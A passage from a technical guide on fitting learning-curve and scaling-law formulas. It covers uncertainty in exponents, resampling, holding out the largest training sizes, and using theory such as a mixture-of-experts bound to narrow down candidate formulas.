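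2. Vary the irreducible loss. Fit the curve with L∞ fixed at each of a range of values, and keep every value that fits the points to within their measurement error. The exponents from all these fits show how uncertain β really is. If they run from 0.3 to 0.6, the data needed for a tenfold cut in excess loss could be anything from 46 to 2,150 times as much. It is then safer to forecast the loss for a modest increase in data than to quote an exponent.

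3. Repeat the training on different samples. Hoiem and colleagues trained one classifier on each quarter of their data, for example, which gives four independent results at that size. The full dataset allows only one sample. Repeating that run with new starting weights shows how much the training process varies, but not how much the result depends on the examples. Viering and Loog also warn that errors in a loss may not follow a normal distribution, because a loss usually cannot be negative, so standard confidence intervals deserve some caution.

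4. Hold out the largest sizes. Fit several formulas to the smaller training sets and see which one best predicts the losses on the larger ones. The gap should be comparable to the planned extrapolation. Someone who wants to forecast the effect of ten times as much data should hold out the top tenfold range, since success at predicting one doubling says little about the next three. After choosing a formula, refit it to all the sizes.

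5. Use theory to rule out formulas, but only where its assumptions can be checked. For a small network with well over 30 examples per weight, fully trained, the 1/n law sets the final exponent to 1. If the training and test losses also stay symmetrical about a fixed midpoint, there is good reason to use p/(2n) + A/n² instead of a general curve with a bend. That leaves two numbers to fit, A and L∞, where the general curve has six. If the network can fit its whole training set at some of the sizes, the curve may rise near the interpolation threshold, and a formula that can only fall is unsafe there.

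Theory helps less with large language models, because the theories that predict exponents from text or from the network's design disagree with each other. Their predictions can serve as candidates to test on the held-out sizes. Upper bounds on the loss also rule out little, since a measured curve can be steeper or shallower than its bound. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives such a bound for models that use only some of their weights on each token. For a function with two continuous derivatives, the bound's exponent is 4/(4 + d), the same as in the dimension argument for noisy answers. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls the bound a conservative baseline.
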